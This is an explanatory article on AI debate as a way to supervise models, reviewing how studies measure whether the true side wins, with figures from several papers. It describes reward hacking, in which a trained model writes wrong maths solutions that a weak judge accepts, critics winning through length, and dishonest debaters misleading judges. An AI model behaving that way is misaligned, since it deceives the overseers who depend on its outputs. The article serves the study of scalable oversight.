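# Measuring Whether True Positions Win More Often Than False Ones in AI Debate

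## What AI debate is and why the winning side matters

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system on questions that its supervisor cannot answer or check alone. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI proposed using debate to train models by rewarding the model whose answer the judge picks. This training can make models more truthful only if the model arguing for the true answer tends to win. Researchers can measure how often it does, and the 2018 paper includes a first attempt.

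### The supervision problem

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and the developers adjust the model to produce outputs that people would score highly. This works as long as the people can tell good output from bad. When they cannot, the training yields models that sound truthful whether or not they are, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). A talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science has no good way to grade it.

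Using a model as the grader does not remove the difficulty. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging whether each solution was correct. Without debate, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a failure known as reward hacking. The researchers could see this because they had reference answers that they had kept out of the training. On a task without reference answers, they would have seen only the rising reward.

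Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks directly. They can't perform others but can recognize success when they see it, as with a robot doing a backflip. Tasks are harder to supervise when the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong and need correcting. Debate continues this chain of criticism until it reaches something the judge can check. It is one of several candidates for scalable oversight, the search for training methods that stay accurate when models become more capable than their supervisors.

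### How a debate runs

In the form that most measurements use, a debate has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question and two possible answers, one true and one false.
2. The experimenter assigns each debater one of the answers to defend.
3. The debaters write short arguments for a number of rounds, either simultaneously or in turns, and can read what the other wrote earlier.
4. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.
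5. If the debate is part of training, the debater whose answer the judge picked receives the reward, and the other debater loses out by the same amount.

The original proposal differs at step 2, where the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In their experiment, however, Irving and colleagues assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest player beats any liar, a model trained to play as well as possible would end up honest. They also noted that debates are needed only during training, after which a user can take the model's opening answer.

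Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about a photograph that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice defends the true answer, that it shows a cat, and Bob has to say that it shows a dog. They can draw rectangles to point at parts of the picture, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge during the whole debate. Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot concede the eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice answers that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. This goes on until they disagree about the colour of one pixel and Bob has no plausible reply. Alice reveals the pixel, the judge picks "cat", and Alice wins. Irving and colleagues played this game informally on a prototype website and reported that the honest player usually won, though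 they published no count.

### Why lying has to be harder than refuting a lie

The proposal depends on its central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Bob's trouble with the grass illustrates the intuition. A false answer has to be consistent with everything else the opponent can bring up. The opponent needs only one contradiction that the judge can see, and each new lie told to protect the answer adds another claim to attack.

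A mathematical example in the same paper shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them. But Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, and if her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves is false. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after a manageable number of steps they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start. The example assumes that Bob can always find the half with the error and that the judge makes no mistakes on the small steps, but real judges do make mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore treated the claim as something to test in each setting, and a theoretical follow-up, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), used models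 of debate to study when it holds.

Debate works as a training method only if true positions win more often than false ones, because the reward goes to the winner and the judge does not know which answer is true. Training strengthens whatever leads to wins. If a model debated a copy of itself on thousands of questions and the side with the true answer won 70% of the time, a model free to choose its side would learn to choose the true one. If the true side won 50% of the time, the choice of side would not affect the reward, and training would only make the model more persuasive. If it won 40% of the time, training would favour false answers. In the last two cases, running more debates would not help, because the same behaviour would still be rewarded.

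Kenton and colleagues ran into a version of this in debates where one role of the model, the generator, solves a problem and the other, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. In early runs the critic's texts grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to side with the longer text. The critic was then beating right solutions as well as wrong ones, so the verdicts carried little information about correctness. When the critic was limited to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The generator's accuracy on problems kept out of training then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training directly on the reference answers. The word limit determined whether the debates rewarded correct mathematics or length, which is a strong reason to measure who wins before trusting the reward. This matters even more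 because proposals such as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, would rest part of the argument for a system's safety on debate.

### The image experiment of 2018

Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues tested the claim on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. For the judge, they trained a neural network to recognise a digit from only a few pixels, chosen at random from those that were not black, and then stopped training it. Its accuracy was 59.4% with six such pixels and 48.2% with four.

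Two players saw the whole image. The honest player claimed the true digit and the liar a false one, and they took turns revealing one non-black pixel each, up to four or six in total. The judge gave the win to whichever claimed digit it rated more likely based on the revealed pixels. The players were search procedures rather than trained models. Before each move, each player tried out 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate the outcomes, so both played close to optimally. To give the liar a free choice of lie, the experimenters played out all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any succeeded.

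In a harder version of the experiment, the liar never had to name a digit and won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong.

| Pixels revealed | Player who moves first | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest win rate, liar names no digit | Honest win rate, liar names a digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
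| 4 | average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar had to commit to a digit, the honest player won 88.9% of the six-pixel games and 85.2% of the four-pixel games. Without that commitment, the honest player won only 59.7% of the four-pixel games, because the liar could adapt the lie to the pixels already revealed. Moving second raised the honest player's win rate by 14 to 17 percentage points without commitment, but by only about 3 points with it.

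These are honest win rates, the share of debates in which the judge picks the honest side's answer, and they are well above the judge's accuracy on random pixels. The honest player did well despite a disadvantage, since it had to defend one digit while the liar could try nine. The break-even point is therefore not 50%, and the win rates don't directly measure an advantage over an equal opponent. However, the rules also favoured honesty, because players could choose pixels misleadingly but could not invent them, whereas debaters writing prose can make things up.

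Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the honest player lost these games because the rules banned revealing black pixels. The best evidence that a digit is not an 8 would be a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke, and the honest player had no way to show it.

### From pixels to language models

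Later experiments used written arguments but kept an information gap, meaning that the debaters see something the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues created one with questions about science-fiction stories: the debaters had read the story, and the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The gap stands in for the superior knowledge of a future model. It is convenient because the experimenters know the right answer and the judge cannot guess it from general knowledge, but it represents only one advantage a model could have over a judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model. On these tasks, the judge did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

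To find out what the opponent contributes, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single model or person argues unopposed for an assigned answer that may be wrong. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, with an expert who may be misleading the evaluator. When the experts were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced them, the difference disappeared. Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that consultancy is also a fairly easy baseline to beat, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time.

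*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used models as debaters in two kinds of contest that recur in most later work. In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself, so both sides are equally skilled. Judge accuracy here equals the honest win rate, because the judge is right exactly when the honest side wins. In cross-play, different models or configurations debate each other, which lets the researchers rank debaters by strength.

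In this literature, the "honest debater" is the one assigned the true answer, and the "dishonest debater" is the one assigned the false answer. A model can be assigned the true answer even if it would have given the false one when asked directly, or be assigned a false answer that it would have given anyway. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that a debater convinced of its false answer might argue as well as its opponent. They tested the effect of such prior stances on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions, which have no agreed right answer. They first asked four models for their views repeatedly, in different wordings, and kept only the questions on which the models were consistent. The models persuaded the judge more often when they defended the view they had given beforehand, although in direct comparisons another model rated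 their arguments for the opposite view as better written. Some of the true side's measured advantage may therefore come from models arguing for what they would have answered anyway, and that advantage could shrink on questions that the models get wrong.

Some protocols don't assign sides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes an answer and a critic decides whether to agree. This is closer to how a developer might use debate, but without a fixed true side and false side to compare, results from such protocols are only indirect evidence about which side has the easier job.

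Even when the sides are fixed, the honest side's win rate varies with the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to people and to several weaker models. The human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. These figures depend heavily on what the judges believed beforehand, since the experimenters had arranged for about half of the people to begin with a false belief about the topic. The honest side's win rate alone therefore doesn't show how much a debate corrected the judge, because it also reflects what the judge already knew.

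Measurements of debate therefore address two questions. The first is how much better a debater does with the true answer than with the false one, which is called the honest advantage. The second is how that advantage changes as debaters grow stronger, against each other and against the judge. Debate is meant for models much more capable than their supervisors, so an advantage that exists today but shrinks as debaters grow stronger would be of little use.

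## Choosing the quantity to measure

The same debates can yield several numbers, some of which give no information about truth. Researchers have reported a debater's plain win rate, the honest side's win rate, the judge's accuracy, and the difference between a model's scores when it argues for true answers and when it argues for false ones. These numbers match in some setups and differ in others, so it matters which one a study reports.

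### Win rates with and without known answers

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Khan and colleagues define it for a match between two debaters, D1 and D2, over a list of questions with two candidate answers each. D1 defends the first answer to every question and D2 defends the second, so D1's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the first answer. Since some answers are easier to defend than others, the researchers then swap the assignments, run the match again and average D1's two win rates. If the average is above 50%, they call D1 more persuasive than D2.

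Researchers can compute this average without knowing which answers are true, so they can use it on the questions debate is supposed to help with, which have no answer key. Khan and colleagues recommend improving debaters by this measure rather than by the judge's accuracy, because accuracy can rise when debaters concede. Models that have learned to be honest often concede when they have to defend a false answer, which makes the true answer easy for the judge to find. If a model conceded every time it had the false side, accuracy would be 100%, but the debates would be useless on any question where the model did not know the answer itself. Khan and colleagues found that rewording part of a prompt for consultants was enough to make them concede on a further 3% of the questions.

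The drawback is that swapping sides cancels out the effect of truth. Suppose D1 beats D2 in 60% of debates when D1 has the true answers and in 50% when it has the false ones. D1's average win rate is 55%, and the true side also wins 55% of all debates. If the figures are instead 90% and 20%, D1's average is still 55%, but the true side wins 85% of all debates, because D1 wins 90% of the time with the true answers and D2 wins 80% of the time with them.

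To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to know the right answers and compute the honest win rate. Khan and colleagues do this by giving one debater the correct answer to every question and counting how often that debater wins. Every direct measurement of the honest advantage therefore comes from questions that somebody could already answer.

### When the honest win rate equals judge accuracy

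In self-play, the judge's accuracy equals the honest win rate. Because both debaters are the same model, it also shows how much easier the true answer was to defend. At 76% accuracy, the model won 76% of the time with true answers and 24% of the time with false ones.

In cross-play, the judge's accuracy still equals the win rate of whichever debater has the true answers, but it now depends on the difference in skill as well as the value of the true answer. For example, a strong debater might win 90% of debates against a weak one when the strong debater has the true answers. If they swap sides, the weak debater might win only 40%. The judge's accuracy is then 90% in one match and 40% in the other, with the same judge and the same questions, so neither figure measures the honest advantage.

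Consultancy has only one advocate, so the consultant's win rate and the judge's accuracy are different things. When the consultant has the true answer, the judge is right if the consultant wins. When it has the false answer, the judge is right if the consultant loses. Khan and colleagues run every consultancy both ways and take the average:

judge accuracy = ½ × (win rate with the true answer) + ½ × (1 − win rate with the false answer)

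If a judge believed every consultant, consultants would win 100% of the time and the judge would be right half the time. In the experiments, consultants who won more often left the judge less accurate. A high win rate is therefore a bad sign in consultancy, though a high honest win rate in self-play is a good one.

### Log-odds and rating points

Percentages are awkward for comparing advantages because a small gain near 100% can change the odds of winning more than a larger gain near 50%. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, from 1:1 to 1.5:1, while going from 90% to 95% multiplies them by about 2.1, from 9:1 to 19:1. Researchers therefore often convert a win rate w into log-odds, the logarithm of w / (1 − w), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

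Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same quantity in different units. On the usual scale, a win rate w corresponds to a rating difference of

d = 400 × log₁₀( w / (1 − w) )

For a win rate of 76%, the odds are 76 / 24, or about 3.17. The base-10 logarithm of that is 0.50, and multiplying by 400 gives a difference of 200 points. A win rate of 60% corresponds to 70 points, 80% to 241 and 90% to 382.

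The conversion also helps with the cross-play example. The strong debater's 90% with the true answers is +382 points, and the weak debater's 40% is −70. If having the true answer gives both debaters the same advantage, then that advantage plus the skill gap is 382, and the advantage minus the skill gap is −70. The advantage is therefore 156 points and the skill gap is 226. Two equally skilled debaters would then have an honest win rate of 71%, whereas averaging 90% and 40% directly gives 65%. Real debaters may gain different amounts from having the true answer, so researchers running a tournament fit two ratings for each debater.

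Elo points from different papers are not always comparable. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues wrote the Elo formula with 500 instead of 400, and on that scale a 76% win rate corresponds to a 250-point lead. Converting ratings back into win rates avoids the problem.

### Separating what debate adds from what the judge knew

A judge that can answer 80% of the questions without help will side with the honest debater 80% of the time even if it ignores the debate. The honest side then appears to have a 241-point advantage, although its arguments had no effect.

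This raw advantage still matters for training because the reward depends only on who wins, not on whether the arguments convinced the judge or the judge already knew the answer. But an advantage that comes from the judge's own knowledge will disappear on questions the judge cannot answer. A study should therefore also report how much the debate added, by measuring the advantage true positions have when the judge decides without a debate and subtracting it from the raw advantage.

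In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the language-model judge was right 48% of the time when it saw only the question and the two answers, and 76% of the time after a debate. On the 400 scale, these percentages convert to −14 and +200 points, so the debate added 214 points. The unaided judge was close to guessing, so almost none of the 76% came from what it already knew. The table below shows the same calculation from the published percentages for the human judges in that study and for three groups of judges tested by Carro and colleagues in 2026.

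| Judge and questions | Unaided accuracy | Honest win rate after debate | Raw advantage in points | Added by debate in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, science-fiction stories | 48% | 76% | 200 | 214 |
| People, science-fiction stories | 60% | 88% | 346 | 276 |
| People, scientific and technological developments | 41.3% | 57.6% | 53 | 114 |
| GPT-5.2, scientific and technological developments | 84.9% | 90.4% | 390 | 90 |
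| Claude Sonnet 4, scientific and technological developments | 85.3% | 79.0% | 230 | −75 |

Claude Sonnet 4's honest win rate of 79% is higher than the 76% in the first row. Anyone who saw only the 79% would have concluded that debate helped this judge, but there is no sign that it did, even if the judge's drop was due to chance. The people in the third row have by far the smallest raw advantage in the table, yet debate added more for them than for GPT-5.2.

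The result of the subtraction depends on how the baseline was measured. Khan and colleagues measured unaided people in a separate round with 24 questions, while the main test of debates used 47, so part of the 276 points could reflect a difference in the questions. Carro and colleagues' before-and-after design compares the same judge on the same question, so the researchers can count how many judges moved towards the truth and how many moved away from it. However, judges who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

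Averages can also hide what happens on the questions that matter most. A judge who knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest has an unaided accuracy of 80%. If debate raises accuracy on the guessed questions from 50% to 75%, total accuracy rises to 90%. The subtraction then gives an advantage of 141 points overall, but the advantage on the guessed questions alone is 191 points. Where there are enough questions, it is better to compute the advantage separately for those the judge gets wrong or is unsure about.

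Khan and colleagues also report the gain as a fraction of the largest gain available, a measure called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with debate − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the full text − unaided accuracy)

A judge who could read the whole story scored 92.5%. Debate therefore recovered 27.6 of a possible 44.5 percentage points, or 62%, and about 60% on a larger set of questions. This fraction is easy to interpret, but it requires a judge who would do well with the missing text. It has no obvious equivalent when the judge isn't able to solve the problem.

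None of these corrections separates the effect of argument from the effect of information. When Khan and colleagues removed the arguments from the story debates and left only quotations that software had checked against the text, the judge became more accurate. Much of the 214 points must therefore come from the evidence that reached the judge, and the free-form arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

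### The agent score difference

An unaided judge is thus a weak baseline when debaters can read something the judge cannot, since almost any method that passes on some of the text would beat it. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring the incentive instead. They ask how much more reward a model would earn under a given method by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. They call this the agent score difference (ASD):

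ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the model has argued for it. p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that answer in a separate run. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

The two probabilities add up to 1.4 in this example because they come from different runs. In the second run, the judge gives 0.6 to the false answer and therefore 0.4 to the true one. A judge can believe the model too readily in both runs and still believe it more when it argues for the true answer. In simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the two probabilities do add up to one. If the model switches to the false answer, its copy takes over the true one, and the judge reads the same arguments as before. The ASD is then the log-odds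 of the judge's belief in the true answer. For a probability of 0.76 it is 1.15, which is equivalent to the 200 Elo points above.

Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing debate with other methods. Their main example is a made-up protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly tell the truth on easy questions. In a trial on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score very well on accuracy, even though it involves no oversight. Its ASD is zero, because the model would earn the same reward for a false answer.

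Like Kenton and colleagues, they consider consultancy with assigned answers too weak a baseline. If the consultant picks its own side instead, the result depends on how honest today's models are. The ASD avoids both problems because it compares the rewards for choosing each side, without assuming how often a model would choose it.

Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong solution to each. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model with no tools. The debaters and consultants were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The researchers tested debates and consultancies of two and four turns. They also tested the unaided judge and Propaganda, their simplified model of RLHF, in which the judge reads a single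 argument for one side and cannot ask questions.

Logarithmic scores become infinite when a judge is certain and wrong, so the reported results use Brier scores, which are based on squared errors. With Brier scores, the printed formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which ranges from −2 to 2. If the model argues for true and false answers equally often, this value can be converted into the average probability that the judge gives to the true answer, as in the last column below.

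| Protocol | Agent score difference (Brier) | Average probability given to the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 1.235 | 0.81 |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | 0.81 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 0.57 to 0.59 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

Debate ranked first in all four versions, but it raised the probability the judge gave the true answer by only 0.03 to 0.05, from 0.81 without help. Debate's lead over consultancy is much larger, mainly because the judge did far worse with consultancy than with no help. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, since Propaganda caused no such drop. But the prompts also differed. Consultants were told that the correctness of their answer and arguments did not matter and that their sole goal was to convince the judge, while the Propaganda models received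 the same prompt as the debaters.

The conversion in the last column also narrows the dispute over which measure to use. When the experimenter assigns true and false answers equally often, the Brier version of the ASD ranks protocols in the same order as the judge's average belief in the truth. The two rankings can differ when the model picks its own side, and in that case the objection to accuracy is strong.

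Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative, and call for more questions, more judges and harder problems. The agents were 2024 models, and the problems were easy enough for the small judge to do well on its own. More fundamentally, the ASD compares a model told to defend the truth with the same model told to defend a falsehood. If the model is bad at defending falsehoods, the measured incentive for honesty will be too high. The ASD is also an average, and a method with a good average could still reward a rare but catastrophic lie. The researchers suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

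### Letting a debater choose its side

When the experimenter assigns the sides, the honest win rate shows what a model could gain by switching to the truth, but not what would happen to the answers it actually gives. To measure that, Kenton and colleagues introduced open debate in 2024. One debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers, and the other has to argue for the alternative. They compared this with open consultancy, where a model argues for its preferred answer without an opponent.

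For this comparison, the researchers reused debates with assigned sides and asked the debater model the same questions directly. In each debate, they then labelled the copy that had defended the model's own answer as the protagonist. By this definition, the protagonist had the right answer on 88% of the questions based on a text that the judge could not see, 84% of the text questions without a hidden source, and 71% of the questions involving images.

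The protagonist's win rate measures how often the judge sides with the model. A high value is good when the model is right and bad when it is wrong, so the win rate is hard to interpret alone. Judge accuracy can also mislead. If the protagonist is right 88% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be 88% accurate but catch no errors. A judge who accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones will catch some errors but be only 84% accurate.

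Kenton and colleagues therefore split the results by whether the model had chosen correctly. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts would reinforce the model's errors along with its correct answers. In open debate, judges followed the model less often, which made them somewhat less accurate when it was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. On questions with a hidden text, overall accuracy was still higher in open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both methods, while weaker judges did worse with open debate. Comparing only overall accuracy would have missed the improvement on questions the model got wrong, which is the main benefit of having an opponent.

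An honest win rate measured with assigned sides may overstate how often judges would catch the errors a model makes on its own. Judges caught a wrong consultant less often when the model had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the experimenter had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models choose wrongly on harder questions, where judges also struggle, while assigned wrong answers are spread across easy and hard questions.

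Elasky and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 with a critic that may agree or disagree with the proposed answer. They replaced accuracy with macro-F1 because judges in consultancy tend to agree with whatever the proposer says. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each score is high only if the judge gives that verdict to most of the answers that deserve it and seldom gives it wrongly. If 88% of the proposed answers are right, a judge who calls every answer correct has an accuracy of 88% but a macro-F1 of 0.47, because the F1 score for "incorrect" verdicts is zero.

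By this measure, a critic improved on open consultancy for three of the five pairs of debater and judge that Elasky and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. The gains on these three pairs were 14.0 to 15.7 percentage points with the main prompts. The critic made no measurable difference on the other two pairs. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more valuable kind of improvement for training, because rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward, whereas accepting a wrong one reinforces flawed reasoning.

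## Setting up debates so that the two sides differ only in truth

The calculations in the previous section assume that the two debaters differ only in the answer they defend. Experimenters have to arrange this, and it is easy to get wrong. If the false answer is absurd, or the model defending it gives up, the honest side wins for reasons that have little to do with debate. Errors in the answer key, or a judge that reacts to the order of the answers, can make a real advantage for the honest side look smaller or disappear.

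### Choosing the questions

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension for long documents. Crowdworkers read each document and wrote questions with four possible answers. Other crowdworkers then answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the document. They also rated how clear each question was, how much of the document it required, and which wrong answer was the most tempting.

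From this set, Khan and colleagues kept only questions about science-fiction stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their judges were unlikely to have read. A question also had to meet five conditions:

1. Every reader with unlimited time chose the right answer.
2. Fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds chose it.
3. Every reader with unlimited time considered the question answerable and unambiguous.
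4. These readers gave it an average rating of at least 1.5 for how much of the text it required.
5. The question writer's answer matched the one the readers had voted for.

With at most five questions per story, this gave them 291 questions for matches between different debaters and 400 for self-play. For human judges, they allowed only one question per story, because people remember what they have read. They also checked these questions by hand and dropped any that made no sense with two answers, such as those where one option was "all of the above", which left 200.

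Unclear questions can lead to errors in the answer key, which push the measured honest win rate towards 50%. Suppose the honest side wins 90% of debates, but the key has the wrong answer for one question in ten. On those questions, the debater defending the answer marked as true wins only 10% of the time. The measured rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%, and the honest side's measured advantage falls from 382 rating points to 263.

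Ambiguous questions also distort win rates. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it in a way that suited its answer. Of 12 such failures they read on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, 11 were due to the judge's logical errors. Reading a few lost debates can therefore show whether a low honest win rate comes from the questions or from the judge.

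The condition about hurried readers removes questions that are easy to answer at a glance, on which the judge could ignore the debate. This seems to have worked, since the unaided model judge was right only 48% of the time. But Khan and colleagues also required all careful readers to agree, which selected questions that the story settles beyond doubt, so the honest debater nearly always has good evidence in the text. On questions where careful readers disagree, the true side may have less evidence, and its advantage could be smaller.

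### Choosing the wrong answer

A debate needs only one of the three wrong answers, and some are much harder to defend than others. Khan and colleagues used the wrong answer that readers had rated the most tempting. Kenton and colleagues usually picked one of the original test's wrong answers at random, but some of their nine tasks required a different method.

| Task | Where the wrong answer came from |
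|---|---|
| QuALITY (stories) | the most tempting answer, as in Khan and colleagues |
| MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA (exam and trivia questions), MMMU (questions with images) | a random wrong option |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | a model's program that produced a different result from the right one |
| PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) | the correct reasoning with its statements negated |
| BoolQ (questions about Wikipedia articles) | the opposite of the right yes-or-no answer |

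A randomly chosen wrong answer inflates the honest advantage if no informed reader would choose it. In a physics question, one wrong option may reflect a common mistake, while another is a thousand times too large. A debater assigned the second option will probably lose under any protocol. The sign of this problem is that the judge does well without help and the honest side wins mostly on questions the judge would have answered correctly anyway. Calculating the advantage separately for questions the unaided judge gets wrong removes many of these cases.

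If a wrong answer is tempting because it is partly right, the honest debater can lose some debates that it did not deserve to win outright. Khan and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only questions on which every careful reader had rejected all the wrong answers.

Kenton and colleagues reused Khan's 400 questions, so the two papers have the same wrong answers for QuALITY. The wrong answers do differ between QuALITY and the other tasks. If the honest side does better on exam questions than on stories, one possible explanation is that the wrong answers to the exam questions are easier to argue against.

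### Giving both sides the same instructions

Swapping assignments gives both debaters an equal share of the easily defended answers, but they can still receive different instructions, even in self-play. Khan and colleagues gave the dishonest debater its own prompt, with tips on how to deceive. This inflated the honest debater's advantage by making the judge more accurate, usually because the dishonest debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

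They therefore gave both debaters the same prompt apart from the assigned answer, and list several further reasons. Different prompts can cause small differences in the debaters' behaviour that show the judge which one is defending the true answer. If a developer trains a model through self-play, its copies should get the same instructions. On a question without an answer key, nobody would know which debater should get the tips on deception.

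The two sides also need equal resources, including the number of rounds, the word limit, space for private notes and the number of drafts. Khan and colleagues gave both sides the same number of drafts when they used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N versions of an argument and a second model picks the most persuasive one. Because the debaters wrote simultaneously, the opponent's real argument was not yet available, so the second model rated every draft against the same one-sentence reply.

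Treating both debaters the same way can still leave clues about which one is dishonest. In another procedure, a critic commented on each draft and the debater rewrote it. The dishonest debater was more likely to mention the critique in its new version, so a judge could have learned to associate the word "critique" with falsehood. Khan and colleagues rejected any draft that contained the word. They noticed such problems by reading transcripts and by judging debates themselves without knowing the answers.

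The same prompt may also suit one model better than another. Having a debater write private notes before arguing raised the ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Adding a message in which the debater confirmed its assigned answer helped Claude 2.1, mainly by making it concede less often. Some changes that worked for Claude models failed for GPT models, and the researchers eventually tested prompts on both families at once. Otherwise, one model could have seemed to have a larger honest advantage only because its prompt was worse at keeping it arguing for false answers.

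### Checking the evidence

If the judge cannot see the source text, a dishonest debater can invent passages that support its answer. Khan and colleagues expect that, without a safeguard, the false side could make up a whole alternative story and the judge would have no way to find out. This flaw in the experiment's design would then hide the honest side's advantage.

The solution was a tool that checks quotations against the story. Debaters put tags around any text they quote, and the software checks only tagged text. It ignores punctuation and capitalization, looks for an exact match, and marks the quotation as verified or unverified. Debaters can see the marks in later rounds, and their instructions encourage them to point out when an opponent has no quotations.

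The tool only helps if the judge pays attention to the marks. To test this, Khan and colleagues took debates on 150 questions and changed the marks on one side's verified quotations to unverified. With their first prompt for the judge, accuracy was about the same whichever side they changed. The judge was giving fake quotations as much weight as real ones. After they added more explicit instructions, accuracy was high when the dishonest side's quotations were marked unverified and low when the honest side's were. This test is worth repeating whenever the judge or its prompt changes.

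The judge was more accurate with checked quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Khan and colleagues also tested arguments without quotations, and accuracy was lowest there because the dishonest debater could lie more easily. The same pattern appeared in consultancy. Khan and colleagues still used quotations and arguments together in their main experiments, because that format is more natural for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

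Kenton and colleagues consider this dependence on checked quotations a drawback of QuALITY, because they doubt that people supervising a superhuman system would have a quotation checker. They also note that extra debate rounds did not improve accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiments, which may mean that pointing out an opponent's flaws helps little on this task. If so, an experiment with verified quotations mostly measures whether the text contains more support for the true answer than for the false one.

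The tool can also make the honest advantage look too small, because debaters sometimes fail to find the right passage. Khan and colleagues looked at why human judges picked the wrong answer after a debate, allowing more than one cause per error. In 67% of these cases, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, the true answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A better search of the same stories might have increased the honest win rate with the same judges.

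The source text given to the debaters can also favor one side. Kenton and colleagues made a version of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, in which both debaters could quote from an expert's explanation of the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the task much simpler. A high honest win rate in this setup shows that the explanation reached the judge, but it reveals little about how the honest side would do if it had to produce the explanation itself.

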